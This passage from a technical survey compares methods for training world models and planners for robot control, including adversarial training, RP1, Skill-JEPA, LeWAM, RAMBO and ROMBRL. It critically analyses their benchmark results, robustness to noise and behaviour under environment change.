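Adversarial World Modeling needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, it looks for small changes to the latent state and the action that make the prediction as wrong as possible, and trains the predictor to be right anyway:

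$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_z| \le \epsilon_z,\; |\delta_a| \le \epsilon_a} \lVert f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2\Big]$$

The limits $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ apply to each coordinate separately. Finding the exact maximum takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm starts from a random perturbation and takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, much like the attacks on image classifiers described earlier. Taking more steps did not consistently help. On PointMaze, the one-step and three-step versions both reached 94%, but an epoch took 120 minutes with one step and 201 with three.

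The purpose is to smooth the predicted cost, so that gradient descent is less likely to stop in a flat region or a poor local minimum. The table gives success rates over 50 trajectories per task, with replanning.

| Task | Unmodified model, gradient planner | Online, gradient planner | Adversarial, gradient planner | Unmodified model, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
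| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training improved the gradient planner by more than two standard errors on all four tasks. The improved planner beat CEM with the unmodified model by that margin only on Wall. Its more practical advantage over CEM is speed, since it needs about a tenth of the time. In two further tasks, a robot arm had to push a rope or a pile of particles into a target shape. Adversarial training raised the gradient planner's score on the rope from 17.7 to 39.5 out of 100, level with CEM. On the particles, it raised the score from 74.1 to 78.7, just below CEM's 80.3.

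The online method helped only on PointMaze. On Push-T, the unmodified model had larger prediction errors on planned trajectories than on expert ones. Online training removed this gap, as intended, but the success rate stayed at 76%. Either these errors were not the main obstacle, or only a few of them mattered and were again lost in the average. The success of adversarial training suggests that the shape of the predicted cost was a larger problem.

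Retraining on one planner's trajectories can also make the model worse for another planner. When the agent executed a single CEM plan on PointMaze without replanning, online training reduced its success rate from 90% to 62%. With replanning, online training raised the rate from 90% to 96%. The added trajectories all came from the gradient planner, so the model may have become less accurate for the plans that CEM tries, though the paper does not test this explanation.

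### RP1: a planner trained on a frozen model

One can also adapt the planner to the model. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, train a small network, RP1, to revise plans. The world model rolls out the current plan $\mathbf{a}_k$, and a learned critic estimates how many steps remain between the predicted final state and the goal. The network $f_\theta$ receives the plan, this estimate $v_k$ and its gradient $\mathbf{g}_k$, and outputs a revision:

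$$\mathbf{a}_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathbf{a}_k + f_\theta(\mathbf{a}_k, v_k, \mathbf{g}_k)\big)$$

Clipping keeps actions within their usual range in the recordings. RP1 revises each plan eight times and uses nine rollouts per decision, compared with CEM's 9,000. Training adjusts the critic and $f_\theta$, while the encoder and predictor stay frozen.

Sommer and Schilling use a critic because latent distance can be a poor planning objective even when the model predicts accurately. Suppose the current latent state differs from goal 1 by (1, 0) and from goal 2 by (0, 1). If the encoder and predictor both stretch the first coordinate by a factor of 3, every prediction stays correct, but goal 1 is now three times as far away as goal 2. Stretching the second coordinate instead would make goal 2 farther away. Retraining on the planner's trajectories improves only the predictions, so it may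 not fix a misleading distance.

On OGBench-Cube with LeWorldModel and goals 25 steps away, CEM succeeded 74.0% of the time with latent distance as the cost function and 80.0% with the critic. RP1 succeeded 92.7% of the time. Some of the improvement therefore comes from using the critic, and some from the learned revisions.

Training a planner through a frozen model also teaches it to exploit the model's errors. In some of RP1's failures, the gripper missed the cube, but LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. A better search cannot fix this error, so Sommer and Schilling added an optional retraining loop. In each round, they ran the trained planners for 3,600 episodes, fine-tuned the world model for one epoch on an equal mix of these episodes and the original recordings, and retrained the planner.

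| World model | RP1 before the loop | RP1 after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% |

Doing nothing succeeds in 56% of these episodes, and PLDM's share of the remaining 44 percentage points rose from 67% to 85%. LeWorldModel's gain is about as large as the standard error of a rate from 150 episodes, although false grasps became much rarer. On the episodes used to choose between rounds, a second round raised PLDM's score from 83.3% to 90.3% but left LeWorldModel's nearly unchanged, at 92.8% compared with 93.0% after the first.

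When trained without the loop, RP1 needs no environment interaction, but Sommer and Schilling used 43,200 simulator episodes to choose among saved versions for each combination of task, model and goal distance. RP1 also has to be retrained for each new world model, so an agent that updated its model after an environment change might need a new planner too, whereas CEM would work with the updated model immediately.

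### Skill-JEPA: candidates that resemble the data

CEM draws its first candidates from a Gaussian distribution that does not depend on the agent's current state. On a four-legged robot with eight joints, such a candidate produces a series of twitches, while the recordings contain coordinated steps. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the actions that the planner searches over so that its first candidates resemble the recordings.

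An autoencoder compresses each sequence of four actions into a code $l$, called a skill. Its decoder turns the skill back into actions and also receives the current latent state, so the same skill can produce different movements in different poses. The predictor takes skills as input instead of raw actions. The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

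The training loss penalizes errors in the predicted latent state and the decoded actions. It also includes a KL term, which measures how far the distribution of skills is from the standard Gaussian that CEM starts from, and a term that prevents collapse. The image encoder, the predictor and the autoencoder are trained together, while the planner doesn't change.

Couso Coddou and colleagues derive a bound that explains the role of the KL term. Let $e(s, l)$ be the prediction error for skill $l$ in state $s$, with a maximum of $B$. Let $q$ be the distribution of skills in the training data for that state and $\pi_0$ the planner's starting distribution. Then

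$$\mathbb{E}_{l \sim \pi_0}[e(s,l)] \le \mathbb{E}_{l \sim q}[e(s,l)] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \pi_0)}$$

A divergence of 0.001 adds at most $0.022B$ to the error on familiar skills, but a divergence of 2 can add as much as $B$, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

The experiments compared planning with skills to planning with raw actions, using three world models on four tasks. Data, architectures and CEM settings were the same for both. With goals 20 steps away, the average success rate was 87% with raw actions and 92% with skills. With goals 80 steps away, it was 42% with raw actions and 62% with skills. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot crosses a maze, skills raised the success rate at a distance of two cells from 0.4% to 38%. Skills made no difference on Reacher.

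Without the KL term, skills in LeWorldModel's version did no better than raw actions on one task and clearly worse on the other three. Skills did not make the model more accurate on the recordings, but they did reduce its error on the planner's first candidates, except on Push-T beyond 40 steps. Success improved there anyway, so skills may also help by concentrating the search on sensible behaviour.

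The bound covers only the first candidates, and CEM moves away from them as it refines its search. On TwoRoom with goals 80 steps away, taking the best of the first candidates succeeded 94% of the time, while running CEM in full over the same skills succeeded 69%. This gap would be expected if refinement led CEM to exploit the model's errors.

### LeWAM: one training run for model and policy

Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, train the encoder, the predictor and a policy together from recordings. The policy learns by flow matching, a way of turning random noise into realistic samples. Training mixes a recorded action sequence $A$ with noise $\epsilon$ in a random proportion $s$, giving $(1-s)\epsilon + sA$, and the network learns to predict the direction $A - \epsilon$ from the noise to the actions. At test time, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction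 to an action sequence. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dyn}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{act}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sig}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ is the prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{act}}$ the flow-matching loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sig}}$ the term that prevents collapse. The policy's loss also updates the encoder, so this is joint training in the full sense.

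All parameters stay frozen during planning. The policy and the predictor alternate to generate candidate plans. Gradient descent then refines these plans, with a small penalty for moving far from the policy's proposals. Over ten simulated tasks, LeWAM averaged 93.5%, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with CEM. On four tasks with goals 100 steps away, LeWAM averaged 46.2% and LeWorldModel with CEM averaged 10.9%.

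Much of this advantage seems to come from the policy rather than a better world model. Without planning, the policy averaged 86.7% on four tasks. When Fu and colleagues removed the policy at test time and ran CEM on LeWAM's dynamics, LeWAM was roughly competitive with LeWorldModel on Push-T and better on OGBench-Cube. Joint training thus did not damage the model and may have improved it for some tasks, but any such improvement does not explain most of the 43-point difference.

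It also changed what the latent state contains. On Push-T, a linear regression recovered the agent's state better from LeWAM's latent state than from LeWorldModel's ($R^2$ of 0.86 against 0.80), but recovered the block's state worse (0.90 against 0.95).

In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) describe a different model with the same name, which also learns dynamics and a policy together. They report that a planner sampling raw actions exploited the model's errors. Searching over the noise that the policy turns into actions worked better, because the policy could have produced every candidate.

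### What carries over to a changed environment

These methods differ in how much the planner or policy influences the world model.

| Method | Trained | Held fixed | Influence on the world model's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online World Modeling | Predictor | Encoder | The planner chooses the transitions |
| Adversarial World Modeling | Predictor | Encoder | None |
| RP1 | Planner and critic | Encoder and predictor | None without the optional loop |
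| Skill-JEPA | Encoder, predictor and action autoencoder | Planner | The planner's starting distribution enters the loss |
| LeWAM | Encoder, predictor and policy | Nothing until planning | The policy's loss updates the encoder |

None of the planning results for these five methods comes from an environment that changed between training and test. Fu and colleagues leave testing with unfamiliar objects, camera viewpoints and contact states to future work. Hegde and colleagues come closest to testing changes in appearance. Their jointly trained latent state was about as insensitive to visual distractors as LeWorldModel's, so learning a policy alongside the dynamics gave no clear advantage in handling distractors.

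Training on the planner's trajectories corrects errors that would hurt planning in any environment, but the added data still describe the old environment. In the worked example, if a change in friction gives every unfamiliar plan a new random error of the same size, about five plans again score above 1 and the earlier corrections don't help. If the change affects only a few plans, most of the corrections remain valid. Like an added prediction loss, the loop can reduce the model's error in the old environment but not the difference between the two environments.

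Skill-JEPA's bound has a similar limit. The KL term keeps the planner's candidates close to familiar skills, but if the block now slides less easily, the model mispredicts the effects of familiar skills too. An unfamiliar colour may also lead to the wrong movement, because the decoder uses the latent state to turn skills into actions.

The loop could still help indirectly by adding more states to the training data. In the earlier Push-T tests, unfamiliar start and goal states alone made LeWorldModel fail much more often. After a change in friction, a planner's failed pushes may also leave the block in places where experts rarely put it. A model retrained on failed pushes from before the change might predict better from those places, even though it learned the old friction. Running the loop after the change would also correct the model's error about friction, but the agent would no longer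 be zero-shot.

### Adversarial training and small changes

Adversarial World Modeling is more directly relevant to a small change in appearance, because a new colour shifts the latent state that the predictor receives. If no coordinate shifts by more than $\epsilon_z$, the shift is among the perturbations that training was meant to make harmless. A less sensitive predictor also makes an encoding error grow more slowly over a rollout.

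However, the goal image has the new colour too. Adversarial training teaches the predictor to output the latent state for the familiar colour, but the planner compares this prediction with a goal encoding that still contains the colour shift. If the predictor carried the shift forward unchanged, the shift would cancel out in this comparison. Training against perturbations could therefore make the predictions more accurate but the comparison with the goal less accurate.

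The perturbations also have to stay small. The settings for the image's latent state were 0.05 on Push-T and 0.20 on PointMaze and Wall. Values of 0.5 or more could sharply reduce success on Wall. The paper suggests that large perturbations destroy the meaning of the latent state. It does not measure how far a new colour moves that state, so it is unclear which colour changes the training would cover.

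There is less reason to expect this training to help when the dynamics change, because the target is always the next state from the original recording, even when training perturbs the action. On a rougher surface, the same push moves the block a shorter distance, but the predictor has learned the distance for the original surface.

It is also uncertain how much the perturbations contributed to the measured gains. Tests on Wall with different perturbation sizes, including zero for both the latent state and the action, showed no consistent difference across the smaller settings. With both at zero, the method amounts to extra training on the original recordings. Since an extra epoch of ordinary training also helped in the sparsely covered parts of Push-T, part of the benefit may have come from longer training.

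The paper suggests only that adversarial training may make a world model more robust to disturbances in the environment. To test this, one could repeat the single-change Push-T experiments with the original DINO-WM, a version with adversarial training, and a version with the same amount of extra training but no perturbations.

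## Training the policy against a worst-case world model

Another form of joint training addresses the difference between the training environment and a changed one, which prediction losses and retraining loops do not reduce. It considers a set of models close to the one that best fits the data and trains the policy for the one where it performs worst, rather than training only in the best-fitting model. If a changed environment resembles some model in the set, the policy should still do reasonably well there.

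The two main methods, RAMBO and ROMBRL, are for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent cannot try actions in the real environment during training. Both train the policy on experience simulated by the learned world model.

### The maximin objective

Let $\bar{M}$ be the model that fits the data best and $J_{\hat{M}}(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in a model $\hat{M}$. The objective is

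$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\hat{M} \in \mathcal{U}} \; J_{\hat{M}}(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{U} = \Big\{ \hat{M} : \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D(\bar{M}, \hat{M} \mid s, a)\big] \le \epsilon \Big\}$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two models' predictions differ for a state and action, and the average is over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses the squared total-variation distance for $D$. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces ROMBRL, uses the KL divergence.

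Suppose policy A stays close to the recorded behaviour and has a return of 8 in the fitted model. Policy B takes a shortcut that never occurs in the data and has a return of 10. Across all the models in the set, A's return never falls below 7, but B's can be as low as 2. Two-stage training chooses B and maximin training chooses A. If the shortcut really works, the agent trained with maximin gets 2 points less than it could have.

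Worst-case training updates the model to lower the policy's return, whereas the decision-aware methods described earlier generally update it to raise the return. An optimistic model does limited harm when real experience can later correct it, but offline training collects no new experience. Chen and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which adapting an offline model to raise the return produced worse policies than leaving the model unchanged.

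The limit $\epsilon$ applies to an average over the data, so the model can deviate most where data are scarce. For example, suppose $\epsilon = 0.001$, the fitted model gives an action in some state a 90% chance of success, and the worst-case model differs from it only there. The KL limit then allows the following:

| Share of the data with this state and action | Largest divergence there | Lowest chance of success |
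|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 85% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 24% |
| None | No limit | 0% |

A neural network cannot change one prediction without affecting similar ones, so real models have less freedom than this. But the pattern explains why the method counters model exploitation: it lowers the predicted return of behaviour that looks good only because there is little data on it, and mostly preserves the predicted return of well-recorded behaviour.

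### What the guarantee assumes

Write $W(\pi)$ for the lowest return of policy $\pi$ over the set. If the real environment $M$ belongs to the set, then $W(\pi) \le J_M(\pi)$ for every policy, so the agent does at least as well in reality as in the worst case. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy that maximizes $W$ and $\pi^*$ any other policy. Then

$$J_M(\pi^*) - J_M(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; J_M(\pi^*) - W(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; J_M(\pi^*) - W(\pi^*)$$

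The agent therefore loses at most the amount by which the worst model underrates the better policy. Chen and colleagues bound this amount with a version of the simulation lemma:

$$J_M(\pi^*) - J_M(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{4\epsilon + \text{sampling error}}$$

The coefficient $C$ is large when the data cover the better policy's behaviour poorly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. Even with $C = 1$ and no sampling error, the bound is below 100 only if $\epsilon$ is less than 0.000025. ROMBRL's main experiments use $\epsilon = 10$, so the bound has no practical use there. The simpler inequality $W(\pi) \le J_M(\pi)$ is still informative, as long as training finds the worst model in the set.

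All of this depends on the set including the real environment. The argument with $W$ also works for a changed environment, but only if the set is wide enough to include it. Chen and colleagues derive values of $\epsilon$ that make the set likely to include the environment that produced the data. When there are finitely many states and actions, this $\epsilon$ shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of recorded transitions. With a large dataset, the formula therefore leaves little room for a later change in friction or mass, and a designer who wants to prepare for one must choose a larger $\epsilon$ by judgement.

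Using the KL divergence also means that, strictly speaking, the guarantee does not cover deterministic environments, including the simulated robots in the main test, even before they change. The divergence between a Gaussian prediction and a deterministic outcome is infinite, however accurate the prediction's mean.

### RAMBO: alternating updates

RAMBO approximates the maximin objective by training the policy and the model in turn.

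1. Fit seven neural networks to the data by maximum likelihood and keep the best five as the world model.
2. Generate short rollouts, of two or five steps, from recorded states.
3. Update the policy to raise its return, using equal amounts of recorded and generated data.
4. Update the model to lower the policy's return while still predicting the recorded transitions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 2,000 rounds in all.

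The model's loss in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = w\,V_\phi^\pi - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \hat{M}_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, $V_\phi^\pi$ for the policy's value in the model and $w$ for a small fixed weight, usually 0.0003. The second term is the ordinary likelihood loss. It takes the place of the hard limit $\epsilon$, so RAMBO does not directly control the size of the set.

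To lower the value, RAMBO uses the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi V_\phi^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V_\phi^\pi(s') - Q_\phi^\pi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log \hat{M}_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\Big]$$

The expression in the round brackets is the value of a predicted step's outcome minus the expected value of the action. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to outcomes worth 8 and 2, so its value is 5. Moving against the gradient makes the better outcome less likely and the worse one more likely. The likelihood term limits this shift on recorded transitions, but little opposes it elsewhere.

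Unlike many two-stage methods, RAMBO does not use the uncertainty penalties described earlier, so it does not have to rely on disagreement between models. Rigter and colleagues tested it on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, with three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert. RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 57.9 when they set $w$ to zero and kept the rollout lengths the same.

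The benefit was uneven, however. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried three settings and reported the best. On four of the 12 datasets, the best setting had $w = 0$, which removes the joint training and leaves only the likelihood loss. On six datasets of AntMaze navigation tasks, RAMBO scored only 67 in total, while the model-free method IQL scored 378. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained with models may be too aggressive in these tasks and run into walls.

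### ROMBRL: including the model's response

When RAMBO updates its policy, it treats the current model as fixed, although the model will soon change in response. Chen and colleagues instead describe the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader, and the model is the follower. ROMBRL combines the return and the limit in one function,

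$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi, \lambda) = J(\theta, \phi) + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar{M} \,\Vert\, \hat{M}_\phi)\big] - \epsilon\Big)$$

and makes three updates in each round:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\mathrm{KL}] - \epsilon\big)\Big)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta\Big[\nabla_\theta J - \big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}\big)^{\!\top} H\, \nabla_\phi J\Big]$$

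The first update changes the model to lower the policy's return while keeping the model near the data. The second enforces the limit on the model's distance from the data by raising the weight $\lambda$ when the model is past the limit and lowering it when the model is well inside. The third improves the policy using two terms. The first term is the gain with the model held fixed, and the second corrects for the model's response. In the second term, the matrix $H$ describes how the model's best parameters shift with the policy, including the effect of the changing $\lambda$.

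The learning rate $\eta$ must be highest for the model and lowest for the policy, so that the policy trains against a model close to its worst case. On one Hopper dataset, the score collapsed to about 3 when the policy learned as fast as the model. Computing $H$ exactly would take too much computation, so ROMBRL approximates it. A ROMBRL epoch takes 32 milliseconds, compared with 28 for RAMBO and 18 for MOBILE, a two-stage method.

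Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the rule on the Walker2d medium dataset to see which part matters. Alternating updates like RAMBO's gave the lowest return. Adding a correction for the model's response, with $\lambda$ held fixed, helped only slightly, and the full rule did much better. They conclude that the policy benefits from anticipating the limit's effect.

The comparison does not establish this, because the full rule also adjusts $\lambda$ during training and the other two versions do not. It lacks a version that uses alternating updates and adjusts $\lambda$. That version matters because the full rule's correction does not always have an effect. Once the model has reached the worst point of the set, a small change in the policy moves that point only along the set's edge. The return is flat in that direction because the point was already the lowest, so the correction is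 exactly zero and the policy's update is the same as in alternating training. Anticipation can therefore help only while the model has not reached its worst case, and much of the gain may come from enforcing the limit properly.

### Scores with and without noise

Chen and colleagues tested ROMBRL on nine D4RL tasks, one for each pairing of the three robots with three kinds of data. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from that policy's whole training history, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour. At deployment, they added Gaussian noise to each state change, with a standard deviation of 5% of that change. The policies had not trained with this noise and did not adapt to it, so the test was zero-shot. Each task was run with three random seeds according to the results tables, but five according to an appendix.

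| Method | How it uses a world model | Without noise | With noise | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | Trained jointly, worst case | 92.8 | 93.4 | −0.6% |
| RAMBO | Trained jointly, worst case | 82.7 | 66.0 | 20.2% |
| MOBILE | Two-stage | 95.9 | 85.3 | 11.1% |
| COMBO | Two-stage | 89.3 | 72.2 | 19.1% |
| CQL | None | 80.4 | 77.5 | 3.6% |
| RORL | None | 89.5 | 78.7 | 12.1% |
| EDAC | None | 93.0 | 68.3 | 26.6% |

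ROMBRL lost none of its score. It started 3 points below MOBILE, a gap that Chen and colleagues attribute to preparing for the worst case, and finished 8 points above it. But joint training alone does not predict robustness in this table. The other jointly trained method has nearly the same objective as ROMBRL but lost a fifth of its score, more than MOBILE did. Losses among the model-free methods varied even more, from 4% to 27%, and RORL, which was designed to be robust, lost more than CQL.

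### How much of the loss comes from the noise

For every method except ROMBRL, the "share lost" column compares scores from two sources. The scores without noise come from OfflineRL-Kit, a public collection of implementations, and the scores with noise come from Chen and colleagues' own runs. If one of those runs went badly for another reason, the lower score would look like damage from noise.

RAMBO shows how much this could matter. Rigter and colleagues published its noise-free score for each task, and these average 83.7, close to the 82.7 in the table. Setting them beside the scores with noise shows where the loss occurred:

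| Data | RAMBO without noise | RAMBO with noise |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, average of three datasets | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| Hopper, average of three datasets | 90.9 | 84.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 85.0 | 80.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 68.3 | 19.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 86.9 | 13.7 |

The last two rows account for about three quarters of the total loss. On the other seven tasks, RAMBO lost 6%. It is hard to see why the same noise would ruin a Walker2d policy trained on medium data and barely affect one trained on medium-replay data, so the two low scores may reflect failed training. The medium dataset is also one for which Rigter and colleagues preferred $w = 0$. If Chen and colleagues used that setting, the RAMBO policy whose score fell most was trained without the worst-case method.

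Other averages also depend on a few runs. On Hopper with medium-expert data, MOBILE scored 79.6 with a standard deviation of 45.5, roughly what two runs near 110 and one near 20 would give. Without that bad run, MOBILE's average over the nine tasks would be about 3 points higher, and its loss would shrink by nearly a third. EDAC's standard deviation is 38 or more on three tasks.

Chen and colleagues also doubled the noise to 10% on the four Hopper datasets, including one from a random policy. ROMBRL's scores stayed the same or rose slightly. They retested the strongest competitor from the 5% test on each dataset, and these scores changed by between −5 and +5 points. These competitors were chosen for doing well under noise, so they are not typical. Still, the small effect of 10% noise on them makes it less plausible that 5% noise alone caused the collapses elsewhere.

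The nine tasks therefore show that ROMBRL's policies tolerate this noise. They are weaker evidence of how much the noise hurts the other methods, and the ranking of RAMBO below MOBILE could change with new runs. Testing each trained policy with and without noise would give a firmer comparison and require no extra training.

### Controlling a simulated fusion reactor

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion. The simulator is a set of neural networks that other researchers trained on data from the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The simulator's transitions are random even before any noise is added. The policy controls quantities such as heating power and torque, and must make one property of the plasma follow a recorded target over about 250 steps. The score is the negative of the total squared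 error, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Plasma pressure | Density | Rotation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | −70.9 | −60.0 | −10.6 | −47.1 |
| CQL | −78.4 | −87.3 | −39.2 | −68.3 |
| COMBO | −84.3 | −67.0 | −69.6 | −73.6 |
| EDAC | −63.4 | −112.5 | −95.4 | −90.4 |
| MOBILE | −133.9 | −75.0 | −257.6 | −155.5 |
| RAMBO | −121.1 | −81.3 | −300.3 | −167.6 |

ROMBRL again has the best average, and RAMBO has the worst of these six. The rotation task dominates the averages, and RAMBO's score there has a standard deviation of 260, so RAMBO's exact rank means little. None of the methods were tuned for these tasks. They all used settings from a Walker2d dataset, which may have suited some better than others.

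Chen and colleagues report tokamak scores only with noise, so the table compares the methods' overall performance under noise but cannot show how much performance any method lost because of it.

### From noise to a lasting change

Adding random noise only mildly simulates a changed environment, because much of the noise cancels out. Suppose an object should move 1 unit at each of 25 steps. Independent noise of 5% per step leaves its final position off by about 0.25 units, or 1% of the distance. Extra friction that shortens every step by 5% leaves it 1.25 units short. Noise can make an unstable robot fall over before the errors average out. But a policy that handles random disturbances may still fail when every push has less effect than it did in training.

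ROMBRL's limit may also be too narrow for such a change. If two Gaussian predictions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, their KL divergence is $\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2$. HalfCheetah's model predicts 17 state variables and a reward, so a limit of $\epsilon = 10$ lets all 18 predictions shift by about one standard deviation on average. Suppose an accurate model has a standard deviation of 2% of a typical state change. A change in the physics that shifts every prediction by 20% of a typical state change then shifts each one by ten standard deviations. The total divergence is 900, which is 90 times the limit.

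A larger $\epsilon$ would cover more changes, and Chen and colleagues found that the best value grows with the disturbance. On one Hopper dataset with 20% noise, an $\epsilon$ of 1 was too small, and raising it to 20 or 50 restored performance. But a designer has to choose $\epsilon$ before knowing what will change. Raising $\epsilon$ also expands the set in every direction, so the policy has to guard against many added models, most of which are unrelated to friction.

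*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022) introduces RFQI, a related model-free method that also optimizes for the worst case. In a test that changed the physics by altering the damping of Hopper's joints, RFQI kept a reward of about 3,000, almost the same as before, while the version without worst-case training fell to about 1,400. In the noise tests by Chen and colleagues, however, RFQI averaged only 30.9 over 12 tasks, the lowest of nine methods. They give no noise-free score for RFQI, so it may have learned less from these datasets, but doing well after one kind of change still doesn't guarantee doing well after another.

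*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to worst-case training with a world model. It trains the policy on trajectories that a diffusion model generates, steering them toward poor outcomes. In tests with changed physical parameters, the policy outperformed both robust and ordinary baselines in most environments. According to the paper, extreme changes may fall outside what the diffusion model generates.

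*DOMAIN* (2023) trains a cautious policy offline with a world model, but without worst-case training. It then tests the policy with gravity from 0.5 to 5 times its training value and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times. Changing friction had a substantial effect on results in Hopper. Testing ROMBRL, RAMBO and MOBILE over the same ranges would show directly whether training against a worst-case model prepares a policy for different physics.

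The results also do not transfer readily to decision-time planners. The adversarial updates lower the predicted return of the policy being trained, and the model needs to be pessimistic only about behaviour that this policy tries. A planner searching the finished model could therefore find plans whose predicted returns the updates never lowered. To apply the maximin objective, the planner would have to find the worst model separately for each candidate plan, which with CEM means thousands of minimizations per decision. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024) leaves the fitted model intact and trains a second, pessimistic model within a KL limit around it, but it too uses the pessimistic model to train a policy.

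The policies in RAMBO and ROMBRL also receive the state as numbers rather than images, so their tests could not include a new colour or camera angle. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate attacks on image-based models, including DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, and identified the encoder as the key to robustness. Training the encoder on adversarial examples made all four families of models they tested significantly more robust. This suggests that a worst-case search over transitions alone would miss an important source of failure for planners that work from images. However, attacks designed to mislead a model differ from ordinary visual changes, such as a recoloured block.

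## Remedies that do not train the model and planner together

Most of the remaining remedies train the model without the planner. Some are applied before deployment, and either vary the training environments or limit the information the encoder passes on. Others keep training the model after the environment changes, so the agent is no longer zero-shot. One of these methods also adds a signal from the planner, which makes it possible to measure what that signal contributes after a change.

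### Varied training environments

Domain randomization trains a model in many versions of an environment, with properties such as colour, mass or layout chosen at random for each episode. A model that relies on one particular background colour predicts badly in most episodes, so training discourages this reliance.

Varying the dynamics makes prediction harder, because the same image and action can have different outcomes. Suppose a push moves the block 1 cm on a rough surface and 3 cm on a smooth one, and both are equally common. A model that receives a single image minimizes its squared error by predicting 2 cm, which is wrong on both surfaces. To do better, it needs several past frames or a context vector from which it can infer the surface.

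More varied training data can help even when the amount of data stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained models on 16,000 Push-T trajectories, either all with one block shape or 4,000 with each of four shapes. On shapes absent from training, the planner succeeded 29% of the time with one training shape and 36% with four. Success on the training shapes was also higher with four shapes, at 51% compared with 44%.

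Sampling environments uniformly spends as much data on easy ones as on hard ones. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* instead proposes WAKER, which collects more data where the world model's estimated error is largest. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose an environment, at random in 20% of cases and otherwise with a preference for those with high estimated error.
2. Run an exploration policy there and record the trajectory.
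3. Train the world model on all the recordings.
4. Roll the model out from recorded states and update each environment's error estimate.

The estimate is the disagreement between several copies of the latent dynamics model. Disagreement predicted danger poorly in some of the earlier planning tests, but here a misleading estimate only makes data collection less efficient.

A bound motivates the procedure. Let $\bar{e}_\theta$ be the model's average total-variation error in environment $\theta$ under an exploration policy that seeks out errors. If training then finds the best policy for the model, that policy's loss in the real environment, for any reward function with rewards between 0 and 1, is at most

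$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{e}_\theta$$

The bound follows from a version of the simulation lemma. It holds separately for each environment, so the environment with the largest error limits the guarantee for the whole set. Collecting data in that environment should lower the error.

WAKER explores with one policy, then trains separate policies for the tasks inside the finished world model. It is therefore a two-stage method, and its results are for policies trained in imagination rather than for planners. In the experiments, simulated robots sorted blocks or crossed uneven terrain, with images as input. The table gives the average score in the worst 10 of 100 randomly drawn environments. In the table, "WAKER" refers to the version that favours the largest errors.

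| Task | Uniform sampling | WAKER | Hardest environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks, point robot | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Sorting blocks, car robot | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Walking over terrain | 749 | 818 | 543 |
| Hopping over terrain | 279 | 342 | 223 |

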